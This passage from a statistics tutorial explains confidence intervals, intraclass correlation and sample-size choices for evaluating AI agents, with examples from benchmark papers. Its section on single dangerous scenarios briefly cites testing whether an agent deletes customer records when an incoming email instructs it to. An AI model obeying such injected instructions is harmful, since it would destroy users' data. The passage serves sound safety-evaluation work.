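For large n, the Wilson limit is about a quarter higher than 3/n, mainly because it belongs to a two-sided interval, which divides its 5% error between the two ends. The exact two-sided limit, 1 − 0.025^(1/n), is close to 3.69/n, as Agresti and Coull note, and Wilson's is close to 3.84/n. With very few trials, Wilson's limit is too low. An agent with an unsafe act rate of 43.4%, Wilson's limit for five trials, would complete five trials without an unsafe act 5.8% of the time, slightly more than the 5% that even a one-sided 95% limit allows.

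The exact one-sided bound is the better choice for a claim about a rare unsafe act. The reader only needs to know how high the rate could be, and the bound's guarantee holds for any number of trials. The tester should choose it before running the trials, because the stated error rate no longer holds if the tester switches to it after seeing zero acts.

A team needs 299 trials without an unsafe act to put the exact bound below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. After 100 clean trials, the rate could still be 3%, which would mean 300 unsafe acts over 10,000 tasks. These figures assume that the trials are independent, which the next section examines, and that the monitor detects every unsafe act. If it detects only half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles.

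### What 95% means

The 95% confidence level describes the procedure used to compute the interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that if testers drew many datasets and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

If a tester runs ten trials of an agent with p = 0.7, the Wilson intervals for five to nine successes contain 0.7. The interval for four successes ends at 0.69 and the one for ten starts at 0.72, so neither contains it. The coverage for this agent is therefore the probability of getting five to nine successes, which is 92.4%. For an agent with p = 0.75, the interval for ten successes also contains p, and the coverage rises to 98.0%. Ten trials can produce only eleven different intervals, so the coverage jumps as p changes, and no ordinary interval formula can hold it at exactly 95%.

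The Wilson calculation treats p as fixed and describes how the data would vary, so it doesn't show a 95% chance that this agent's p lies between 0.40 and 0.89, although people often read the interval that way. A probability for p requires a starting opinion about p, which Bayesian methods include. The misreading does little harm here, because a Bayesian who starts with every value of p equally likely gets an interval from 0.39 to 0.89. It can do real harm when there is strong prior knowledge. The Wilson interval for one success in one trial runs from 21% to 100%. But if an agent that had failed a task in 500 earlier trials passes once after a trivial change of wording, few people should be 95% sure that its success rate now exceeds 21%.

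The Wilson interval estimates p, not the share of successes in the next batch of trials. Another ten trials add their own chance variation to the uncertainty about p, so their share of successes can easily fall outside the interval. The interval also does not account for grading errors or unnoticed changes in conditions, which more trials do not correct.

### Four rivals

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which many textbooks call the exact interval, also inverts a test but uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the value of p at which X or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the value at which X or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

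The Agresti-Coull interval uses Wilson's centre in the Wald formula. It is p̃ ± z√(p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + z²)), where p̃ = (X + z²/2)/(n + z²). Agresti and Coull devised a version for teaching that adds exactly two successes and two failures, because students can remember it.

The other two intervals are Bayesian. They start from a prior, a distribution that describes the tester's beliefs about p before seeing the data, and update it to a posterior. Beta distributions are convenient priors for success rates because a Beta(a, b) prior and X successes in n trials give a Beta(X + a, n − X + b) posterior. The interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives all values of p equal weight. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1. Brown and colleagues set the lower Jeffreys limit to 0 when there are no successes and the upper limit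 to 1 when there are no failures.

| 95% interval | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 100 | Coverage at p = 0.7, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | 0.17 to 1.03 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0 to 0 | 84.0% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.43 | 0.23 to 0.88 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0 to 0.037 | 92.4% |
| Agresti-Coull | 0 to 0.49 | 0.23 to 0.88 | 0.39 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.044 | 95.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 0.52 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0.35 to 0.93 | 0 to 0.036 | 98.9% |
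| Jeffreys | 0 to 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.91 | 0.39 to 0.91 | 0 to 0.025 | 92.4% |
| Uniform prior | 0.004 to 0.46 | 0.22 to 0.88 | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.0003 to 0.036 | 92.4% |

Coverage varies greatly with p, so Agresti and Coull averaged it over all values of p from 0 to 1. With five trials, the average coverage is 64.1% for Wald, 95.5% for Wilson and 99.0% for Clopper-Pearson. With thirty trials the figures are 87.5%, 95.2% and 97.3%, and with a hundred they are 92.2%, 95.1% and 96.5%. Wilson covers better than Wald mainly because of where its intervals are centred. They are shorter than Wald's whenever the observed share lies between 0.15 and 0.85.

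Brown and colleagues also compared average widths. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are almost equally wide, and Agresti-Coull is wider than Jeffreys by 0.02 to 0.04 for samples of up to about 20. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 trials or fewer. For more than 40, they recommend Agresti-Coull for its simplicity, since the three intervals are then very similar. In a published comment on that paper, Agresti and Coull accept the ranking and say they prefer Wilson for practical work.

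Bowyer and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates, simulated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Wald and bootstrap intervals contained it less often than their stated level at every size. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap resamples the observed results, so in the extreme case where all five results are failures, every resample is also five failures. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals stayed close to their stated level, and the paper recommends either.

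But the simulation favors the Bayesian interval, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. A Bayesian interval always has its stated coverage on average over its own prior. When they repeated the simulation with models that tend to do well or badly, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than Wald and often did better, especially in small samples, which is a weaker result than the main one. The Wilson interval doesn't use a prior, so its good performance doesn't depend on such a match, though it is also an average over the same range of rates.

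### Average or guaranteed coverage

Unlike the others, the Clopper-Pearson interval has coverage of at least 95% for every value of p. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative", and statisticians have argued for decades about whether the guarantee is worth the extra width.

Agresti and Coull argue for judging an interval by its average coverage, because most people who use confidence intervals understand 95% as the long-run share of correct intervals over many different problems, and few have the worst possible p in mind. By that standard Clopper-Pearson is miscalibrated. With five trials, its 95% interval contains the true p 99% of the time on average, which makes it wider than necessary. At every sample size they report, Wilson's coverage is closer to 95% than Clopper-Pearson's for more than 90% of the possible values of p.

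In two other comments printed with the paper by Brown and colleagues, George Casella and the pair Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argue for guaranteed coverage. Casella writes, "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Corcoran and Mehta point out that too little coverage is worse than too much, since an interval with too much is at least as reliable as its stated level. They also dispute that a guarantee has to make intervals much wider, because computers can search for guaranteed intervals shorter than Clopper-Pearson. With 25 trials, the Blyth-Still-Casella interval's coverage never drops below 95%, and its average width exceeds that of the Jeffreys interval by at most 0.025. It is also shorter than the Wilson interval when p is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

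The Wilson interval's coverage can fall well short when the true probability p is close to 0 or 1, as it is for rare unsafe acts and reliable agents. With ten trials, Agresti and Coull put its lowest coverage at 83.5%, for p near 0.018 or 0.982. With a hundred trials, the lowest coverage is still only 83.8%, though it occurs closer to the extremes, at p of about 0.002 and 0.998.

These misses are less alarming than they look because of their direction. Suppose an agent commits an unsafe act in slightly under 1.8% of trials. If ten trials contain no unsafe acts, the interval runs from 0 to 0.28 and contains the true rate. If they contain one, the interval starts at 0.018, just above the true rate, and misses it. Every miss at this rate therefore overestimates the danger. At the other end of the scale, the misses underestimate the success rate of a very reliable agent, such as one that succeeds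 in 99.8% of trials. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false reassurance need not worry much about this dip.

Whether an interval needs good average coverage or guaranteed coverage depends on its use. Readers of a table with dozens of cells need good coverage on average across many different rates, which the Wilson interval provides. A claim that an agent deletes customers' files in fewer than 3% of trials concerns a single unknown p, and good coverage at other values of p doesn't help a reader who relies on that claim. In that case, an interval or bound with guaranteed coverage is worth a little extra width.

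### What a prior adds

A prior lets a tester state the probability that p lies in some range, which is what people want to say anyway. It can also include earlier results. If the previous version of an agent succeeded in 180 of 200 trials and a lightly edited version succeeds in three of five, the tester has good reason to think that the new version's true success rate is nearer 0.9 than 0.6, but Wilson's formula can't take the earlier trials into account. Bayesian models also extend to more complicated designs, including groups of related questions, for which Bowyer and colleagues found no ready-made alternative that worked in small samples.

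The objection to Bayesian intervals is that somebody has to choose the prior, and a developer with a product to release has a stake in the result. With an optimistic prior, three successes in five trials can produce an interval that looks good. Bowyer and colleagues grant that informative priors can narrow the interval, but only reliably when the prior information is true, which testers can seldom check. They therefore use the uniform prior.

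Even a prior meant to be neutral affects the estimate when no unsafe acts are observed. After five trials without one, the uniform prior gives an expected rate of 1 in 7, because it initially gives equal weight to rates of 90% and 1%. The upper limit is 46% with the uniform prior and 38% with Jeffreys. More trials do not close the relative gap. After 1,000 trials without an unsafe act, the limits are 0.37% and 0.25%, so two honest teams with identical data could report upper limits that differ by almost half.

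Brown and colleagues recognised that the Jeffreys upper limit after zero events is so low that coverage drops sharply for true rates just above it. Their modified version replaces it with the Clopper-Pearson limit. For ten trials with no events, this raises the upper limit from 0.22 to 0.31. A safety team that prefers Jeffreys should use the modified version or openly defend its prior.

### Five episodes per cell

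Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, use Wilson intervals for cells with very few trials. In one of their simulations, fifteen agents running on the same model hold deposits in a bank. In each of twelve rounds, every agent states a probability that it will withdraw, and the simulator randomly draws the decision from that probability. Too many withdrawals ruin the bank, even though it could pay everyone in full if they waited. Each episode is one trial and succeeds if the bank survives.

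The researchers tested seven models in three such settings (the others concern the renewal of loans and the funding of a project) under four conditions. In the baseline, agents could not make agreements. In the other three conditions, they could accept payment for a binding promise to stay, sign an unpaid agreement that the bank proposed, or form a coalition among themselves. The researchers ran five episodes for each of the 84 combinations of model, setting and condition. An appendix gives every success rate with its 95% Wilson interval. Five trials can produce only six success rates, from 0/5 to 5/5, so the table contains only six different intervals.

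| Successes in five episodes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.04 to 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.12 to 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.23 to 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.57 to 1.00 |

Only the first and last of these intervals don't overlap. Claude Sonnet's bank failed in all five baseline episodes and survived all five with a coalition. Five episodes are enough to show that the coalition made a difference in this case. GPT-sol's bank went from no survivals to one. The main results table marks this as an increase, but the two intervals share most of their range. Overlap is a crude check, and a proper comparison needs an interval for the difference, which a later section covers.

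Fu and colleagues rightly call the intervals for single cells "correspondingly wide" and treat the rankings within cells as descriptive. In their main text, however, they rank the mechanisms by averages over the seven models. Coalitions come first in bank runs and unpaid agreements come first in loan renewal, but these leads are slim when counted in episodes. In bank runs, 26 of 35 banks survived with coalitions and 25 with agreements. In loan renewal, agreements succeeded in 22 episodes and coalitions in 20.

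The ranking is based on a finer measure, the participants' total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, where coalitions lead in bank runs by 0.737 to 0.615. The standard errors of those averages are 0.169 and 0.147, so this lead is not secure either. Further tests with four of the models, under easier and harder economic conditions, give the ranking better support. The same mechanism led each time in both settings, and in loan renewal under hard conditions it led by a wide margin, 0.770 to 0.250. The finding that coalitions beat the baseline in bank runs looks much firmer, since coalitions had 26 survivals and the baseline had 8.

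More episodes would have settled more of these comparisons, and Wilson's formula gives the number needed for a chosen margin. When half the trials succeed, the half-width of the interval is z/(2√(n + z²)). A margin of 20 percentage points takes 21 trials per cell, and a margin of 10 points takes 93. A 10-point margin in all 84 cells would therefore take 7,812 episodes instead of 420.

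## Repeats of one task and samples of many tasks

Each Wilson interval in the previous section describes one cell. Most evaluations run a few trials on each of many tasks, so the total number of trials is a poor guide to how much the tester has learned. Five trials of the Paginator task measure how reliably an agent solves that task, but they give almost no evidence about its success on other programming tasks. One trial on each of five different tasks would at least provide a small sample of programming tasks.

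In statistics, the unit of analysis is whatever a study samples independently. The unit is the trial for a claim about one cell, but the task for a claim about programming tasks in general. Repeating a task measures performance on that task more precisely but doesn't add another task to the sample.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

An evaluation with 50 tasks and several trials of each can estimate the success rate p of any one cell, the average of p over those 50 tasks, or the average of p over a wider population of similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) calls the average over a fixed set of test items "benchmark accuracy" and the average over all potential similar items "generalised accuracy". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper as AI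 800-3.

The average score on the benchmark is the simplest estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. If a tester repeats an evaluation to measure benchmark accuracy, the tasks stay the same and only the trial results change. A repeat to measure generalised accuracy would also use a new sample of tasks, whose difficulty would affect the score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

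A developer needs benchmark accuracy to check whether an update broke anything on a fixed test suite. Generalised accuracy is the measure needed by a company predicting how an agent will handle next month's requests, and by most readers of a published score, since few of them care about those particular 50 tasks.

Estimating generalised accuracy requires the extra assumption that the tasks resemble a random draw from the population. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that the way people build benchmarks does not guarantee this, and that more attempts at the same tasks cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from only twelve Python projects. An interval for "programming tasks in general" that treats them as a random sample is too optimistic by an amount that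 nobody can calculate from the scores.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose the tester draws n tasks at random from a population of tasks and runs m independent trials of each. Let p_i be the agent's success rate on task i. Across the population, these rates have a mean μ, which is the generalised accuracy, and a variance B, the between-task variance. The within-task variance W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), and it measures how much results vary from trial to trial on the same task.

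The observed success rate on one task differs from μ for two reasons. The task may be easier or harder than average, which contributes variance B, and its m trials may go well or badly by chance, which contributes W/m on average. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up to B + W/m. Averaging over n independent tasks divides this by n, so the variance of the overall score is

B/n + W/(nm).

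Running more trials per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. When estimating accuracy on the benchmark itself, the tasks are fixed, so the first term disappears and the variance is W/(nm).

With results of 0 and 1, B and W always add up to μ(1 − μ), the variance of one trial of a randomly chosen task. The share of this total that lies between tasks is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

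ICC = B/(B + W).

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) equals the correlation between two trials of the same randomly chosen task. It is 0 when every task has the same success rate, and 1 when the agent either always or never solves each task, so repeats add no information.

The ICC can also be calculated from how often trials disagree. Two trials of the same task differ with average probability 2W, and two trials of different tasks differ with probability 2μ(1 − μ). The ICC is 1 minus the ratio of the first probability to the second. In the two identical ComponentBench sweeps described earlier, 17.3% of tasks changed result. At a pass rate of 52.5%, trials of two different tasks would differ 49.9% of the time, so the ICC was about 0.65. A tester can get this rough estimate from any two such sweeps.

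Writing the variances in terms of the ICC makes them easy to compare with the usual formula, which treats all nm trials as independent.

| Target or method | Variance of the score |
|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | μ(1 − μ)/(nm) × (1 − ICC) |
| All trials pooled as independent | μ(1 − μ)/(nm) |
| Generalised accuracy | μ(1 − μ)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ICC] |

Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (m − 1)ICC the design effect. The number of trials divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would provide as much information. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which reports an experiment on automated edits to large R files, applies the same correction to its repeated pairs of trials.

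### Fifty tasks with five trials each

Suppose an agent succeeds in 200 of 250 trials, five on each of 50 tasks, and the ICC is 0.6. The total variance per trial is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, of which 0.096 lies between tasks and 0.064 within them.

The pooled formula gives a standard error of √(0.16/250) = 0.025, or a 95% margin of ±5.0 percentage points. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error is √(0.064/250) = 0.016 and the margin is ±3.1 points. For generalised accuracy, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, which makes the 250 trials equivalent to about 74 independent ones. The standard error is then √(0.16 × 3.4/250) = 0.047 and the margin is ±9.1 points.

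The pooled interval is thus too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalised accuracy. Switching from the Wald to the Wilson formula doesn't help, because the problem is the count of 250, which both formulas use. The Wilson interval for 200 successes in 250 trials runs from 75% to 84%. Using the effective sample size instead of 250 widens it to 69% to 88%, which is a reasonable interval for generalised accuracy.

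Pooling can overstate uncertainty. If an agent always solves 25 of the 50 tasks and never solves the other 25, every sweep scores exactly 50%. Its benchmark accuracy then has no uncertainty, yet the pooled formula gives ±6.2 points. The formula assumes that every trial is independent and has the same chance of success, but here the chance is 100% on half the tasks and 0% on the rest, and the tester runs each task the same number of times.

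A tester doesn't need to know the ICC to calculate either margin. For generalised accuracy, the tester treats the 50 observed success rates as 50 measurements and divides their standard deviation by √50. This captures both sources of variance, because the observed rates vary by chance as well as with task difficulty. For benchmark accuracy, the tester averages p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) over the tasks, divides by n(m − 1) and takes the square root. Like the Wald interval, both methods give a margin of zero if every trial succeeds.

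Milletarì and Kundu show the size of the error by simulating 20 tasks with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 trials per task, the average success rate was 0.4825. Its standard error was 0.073 when trials were grouped by task and 0.025 when all 400 were pooled. More trials per task would widen this gap. At 100 per task, the pooled standard error would fall to about 0.011, but the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks would still be about 0.065.

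NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows the same effect with real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It computes the standard error from the spread of scores across questions, as described above. The resulting intervals are valid for generalised accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also tested whether a generalised linear mixed model could narrow the intervals for generalised accuracy. This model assigns each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and calculates the probability of success from the two. It treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one. On 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method gave similar estimates with less uncertainty. The improvement depends on the added assumptions about how difficulty varies, which the tester can check to some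 extent using the fitted model.

### A pooled interval in practice

*Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani et al., 2026) uses the same design as the worked example, 50 tasks with five trials each. The agent enters hotel bills into an accounting program, and a trial succeeds only if the agent allocates the whole amount to the right lines. The paper compares three ways of managing the record of earlier steps that the agent sees: keeping everything, keeping only the last five tool calls, or keeping those five and adding a short summary of older ones.

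| Record the agent sees | Success rate | Standard deviation across five sweeps | Pooled 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.0% | 4.4 points | 65.1% to 76.3% |
| Last five calls | 79.0% | 8.2 points | 73.5% to 83.6% |
| Last five calls and a summary | 91.6% | 1.7 points | 87.5% to 94.4% |

The Wilson intervals are based on 250 trials per row. If the ICC were 0.6, the first row's margin of roughly ±5.6 points should be ±3.6 for these 50 bills and ±10.4 for hotel bills in general. The researchers present their results as evidence about a class of business workflows, so the wider margin applies to each success rate. That margin doesn't directly settle whether one method beats another, because all three used the same 50 bills. The next section covers that comparison.

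Lodha and colleagues repeated the comparison on 30 travel receipts and 32 receipts for meals and gifts. The three methods ranked in the same order both times, and the gain from the first to the third was again about 20 points. These results are better evidence for the paper's general claim than the pooled intervals, because further repeats of the hotel bills could not show whether the claim holds for other kinds of receipt.

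They also calculated an interval from the five sweep scores, which suits benchmark accuracy. This interval accounts for any disturbance that affects a whole sweep, such as a busy server. The scores in the second row have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, but we would expect at most 5.8 if the 50 trials in a sweep were independent. With independent trials, five sweeps would produce a standard deviation that high about 9% of the time if all the bills were equally hard, and less often if they weren't. The excess may be chance, or trials in the same sweep may have had something in common.

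### Sixty-four trials per question

The worked example assumed an ICC of 0.6. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the ICC by running 64 trials of each question. One of its benchmarks was GAIA, whose questions have short answers but require reasoning and tools. Level 1 questions take at most five steps, Level 2 questions take five to ten, and Level 3 questions have no limit. The paper tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on all 165 questions of the validation set.

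The last column of the table is twice the within-task variance, which follows from the published figures.

| GAIA level and model | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two trials of a question disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (53 questions), GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| Level 2 (86 questions), GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
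| Level 3 (26 questions), GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

Most of these values are above 0.5, so repeats of a GAIA question are far from independent evidence about the agent's general ability. With 64 trials per question and an ICC of 0.745, the design effect is 48.

Mustahsan and colleagues give two contradictory formulas for the standard error. In their section on confidence intervals, they divide μ(1 − μ) by the total number of trials, which treats all trials as independent. In a later section, they split the variance into between-task and within-task parts, as above. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require several documents, GPT-5 scored 77.3% over 50 questions with 64 trials each, or 3,200 trials in total. The first formula gives a margin of ±1.5 points, but the paper's table gives an interval of 68.9% to 85.8%, or about ±8.5 points.

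The table agrees with the split formula and is sound for generalised accuracy. A reader who used the simple formula from the same paper would report a margin almost six times too small. For benchmark accuracy on the 50 questions, the margin is about ±1.0.

The paper also recommends 8 to 16 trials per question for a stable ICC on GAIA's easier levels and about 32 on Level 3. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimated ICC falls steadily from 0.428 with two trials to 0.304 with 64. Much of this decline occurs because the researchers estimate the between-task variance, B, from the variance of the observed success rates, which is B + W/m and therefore too high when m is small. This bias is large enough to account for the whole decline. Subtracting W/m from the estimate removes the bias, so testers may need fewer trials than the paper suggests, although an ICC from 26 questions will still be imprecise.

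### Why a high ICC is not the same as consistency

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the ICC as a measure of how consistently an agent behaves. On Level 3, they conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent than GPT-4o because its ICC is twice as high. But two trials of GPT-5 on the same question disagree more often than two trials of GPT-4o, about 19% of the time compared with about 9%. GPT-4o's rate is lower mostly because it nearly always fails.

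The ICC depends on how varied the tasks are as well as on how variable the agent is. GPT-4o's success rates on Level 3 are nearly all close to zero, so they vary little between tasks, and even a little chance variation makes up most of the total variance. The paper acknowledges that tasks too similar in difficulty can produce a low ICC, but it does not account for this when comparing the two models.

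A real gain in accuracy can come with a lower ICC, contrary to the abstract's stronger claim that gains in accuracy "are only trustworthy if ICC also improves". An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 50% and an ICC of 1. If an update makes it solve every task 90% of the time, its accuracy rises to 90% and its ICC falls to 0. Most users would welcome the update, though anyone who relied on the tasks that always worked would now see them fail 10% of the time.

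When two agents have the same accuracy on the same tasks, their ICCs can be compared fairly, because B + W is equal for both and a higher ICC must mean less variation within tasks. In the paper's example, two agents have 73% accuracy and ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. Two trials of the same task disagree 13% of the time for the first agent and 28% for the second. In most other cases, the within-task variance is a better measure of consistency, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting it as well.

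In an example from NIST, a group of models scored about 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", a set of logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The score alone doesn't show that results on any one table question were more consistent than on any one logic question, or that the table questions varied more in difficulty.

Some papers group scores by something other than task when they calculate an ICC, so a reader has to check what the groups are. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), for example, measures how much of the variation in scores on a given task comes from differences between agent configurations. According to the paper, pooling raw scores from several tasks would count differences between tasks as differences between configurations and make the ICC higher than it is on any single task.

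### Other groups of related trials

Tasks can come in groups. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that creates many versions of a school mathematics problem by changing the names and numbers in a template. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark, treats results from the same template as related, so its bootstrap resamples whole templates with replacement.

In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent designs a code library, and three other agents then write programs with it. The researchers collect 2,178 programs for each designer, but these depend on only 45 libraries, three for each of 15 design tasks. Results from programs that share a library are related, because a flaw in the library can spoil many of them at once. The researchers therefore count each library with all its programs as a single observation.

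The researchers calculate their "rerun" standard error using only the variation among the three libraries for the same task. They state that the resulting interval describes how much a designer's score would change if the researchers repeated the evaluation on the same tasks. The model Fable 5.1 scores 47.5, with an interval of 46.4 to 48.5. This is narrow for an evaluation with only 15 tasks, and it would be much wider if it covered library design in general. The researchers also caution that three libraries per task are too few to guarantee 95% coverage.

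If a shared language-model judge tends to favour one agent's style, all of that agent's scores shift in the same direction. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) includes this effect in its variance formula and finds that it can be reduced only by adding judges, not test items.

### More tasks or more trials

When the total number of trials, nm, is fixed and new tasks are freely available, the tester can reduce the variance B/n + W/(nm) only by increasing the number of tasks, n, because the second term depends only on the total. The best design for generalised accuracy therefore runs each task once. The table continues the example with 80% success and an ICC of 0.6.

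| Tasks × trials per task | Total trials | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 25 | 250 | ±3.1 | ±19.5 |
| 50 × 5 | 250 | ±3.1 | ±9.1 |
| 250 × 1 | 250 | ±3.1 | ±5.0 |
| 50 × 1 | 50 | ±7.0 | ±11.1 |
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | ±1.6 | ±8.7 |

With 50 tasks, going from five trials per task to twenty requires 750 more trials and narrows the margin for generalised accuracy by less than half a point. Even with unlimited trials per task, the margin would still be ±8.6 points.

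Mustahsan and colleagues also advise using as many tasks as possible and adding repeats only when the tasks run out. In their example, 100 questions with four trials each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 trials each. They assume that the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance and call this typical, although it implies an ICC of 0.83, higher than any they measured. The advice still holds at lower ICCs, since the reduction is 66% at an ICC of 0.6 and 61% at 0.304.

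The tester needs repeats to separate B from W, and so to calculate the narrower margin for benchmark accuracy and find out which tasks are unstable. Two or three trials per task are enough for a rough estimate of B and W if there are many tasks.

New tasks also cost money, since somebody has to write each one, build its environment and check its grader. If preparing a task costs c times as much as running a trial, the number of trials per task that minimises the variance for a given budget is

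m = √(c × W/B) = √(c × (1 − ICC)/ICC).

With an ICC of 0.6, the formula gives about six trials per task if a new task costs 50 times as much as a trial. If a new task costs no more than a trial, the formula gives less than one, so it is best to run each task once.

### One dangerous scenario

Many safety questions concern a single scenario, such as whether an agent will delete customer records when instructed to in an incoming email. The team then needs to estimate p for one cell, and trials of other tasks don't help. It should spend its budget on repeats of that scenario. If 299 trials produced no deletions, the exact upper bound from the previous section would put the deletion rate below 1%.

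One clean trial in each of 299 randomly chosen scenarios supports a different claim, that the average rate across such scenarios is below 1%. An agent can have a low average rate and still have a serious weakness. If it acts unsafely half the time in one scenario out of 250 and never in the others, its average rate is 0.2%. Running each scenario once would miss the problem half the time, while running each five times would miss it only 3% of the time. The average is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the scenario that works best and keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

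When a mixed design produces no unsafe acts, the upper bound on their rate depends on how the risk varies across scenarios. Suppose a team runs five trials in each of 60 randomly chosen scenarios, and none of the 300 trials produces an unsafe act. If unsafe acts occur independently at the same rate in every trial, the upper bound is 1.0%. If each scenario either always or never triggers one, the repeats add no information, so the team has only 60 independent observations and the bound is 4.9%. The team can't tell from the data which case is closer to the truth, because all-zero results have no variance to split between and within scenarios. A claim about scenarios in general should therefore use 4.9%. For the average over those particular 60 scenarios, 1.0% is valid in either case.

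A team with a limited budget can combine the two approaches by running a few trials in many scenarios, then running more in the scenarios that produced an unsafe act or a near miss. It should estimate the rate in each of these scenarios from the new trials alone. The team picked these scenarios because of their original results, so including the original trials would make the rate look too high.

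## Comparing two conditions with repeated trials

A developer who edits an agent's prompt wants to know how much the success rate changed, so the most useful result is an interval for the difference between the two rates. The calculation depends on the design. If a tester repeats one task many times under each condition, the two sets of trials are independent samples. If the tester runs both conditions on the same list of tasks, the two conditions can be compared on each task, and the analysis should pair the results that way.

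### One task under two conditions

Suppose an agent solves the Paginator task in 5 of 10 trials with the old prompt and in 8 of 10 with the new one. The observed difference in success rate is 0.30. The Wilson interval is 0.24 to 0.76 for the old prompt and 0.49 to 0.94 for the new one.

In 1998 the statistician Robert Newcombe proposed a way to build an interval for the difference from two Wilson intervals. Call the Wilson limits l₁ and u₁ for the old prompt and l₂ and u₂ for the new one. Newcombe's interval for p₂ − p₁ has the limits

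lower: (p̂₂ − p̂₁) − √((p̂₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − p̂₁)²)

upper: (p̂₂ − p̂₁) + √((u₂ − p̂₂)² + (p̂₁ − l₁)²).

The difference is small when p₂ is low and p₁ is high, so the lower limit uses the distances from p₂ down to l₂ and from p₁ up to u₁. The formula adds the squares of these distances because the variances of independent estimates add. In the example the distances are 0.310 and 0.263, which combine to 0.407, so the lower limit is 0.30 − 0.41 = −0.11. For the upper limit the distances are 0.143 and 0.263, which combine to 0.300, so the limit is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. The results of ten trials of each prompt are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 60.

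Newcombe's formula also gives intervals for the two bank-run comparisons in Fu, Xu and Ren's simulation. For GPT-sol, the change from zero survivals in five episodes to one in five has an interval from −0.26 to 0.62, which includes zero, so the data do not support calling it an increase. For Claude Sonnet, the change from zero in five to five in five has an interval from 0.39 to 1, which is entirely above zero.

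Newcombe compared eleven methods, mainly with 5 to 50 observations per group, and found that his had better coverage than any of the simple ones, according to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*. His method is still an approximation because it combines two separate intervals, one for each rate. *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026) proposes an alternative that takes every pair of rates (p₁, p₂) inside an elliptical region around the observed results and reports the smallest and largest difference among those pairs.

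### Overlapping intervals can hide a difference

Many readers compare two conditions by checking whether their intervals overlap, which can miss a real difference. Suppose the old prompt succeeds in 50 of 100 trials and the new one in 65 of 100. The Wilson intervals overlap, running from 0.40 to 0.60 and from 0.55 to 0.74, but Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.28, which excludes zero.

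The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two half-widths. If each interval has half-width h, they separate only when the observed rates differ by more than 2h, but the interval for the difference has a half-width of only about 1.4h (√2 × h). Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap therefore gives a false alarm rate of about 0.6%, not 5%. For independent samples, separate intervals are good evidence that the rates differ, but overlap is not evidence that they are equal.

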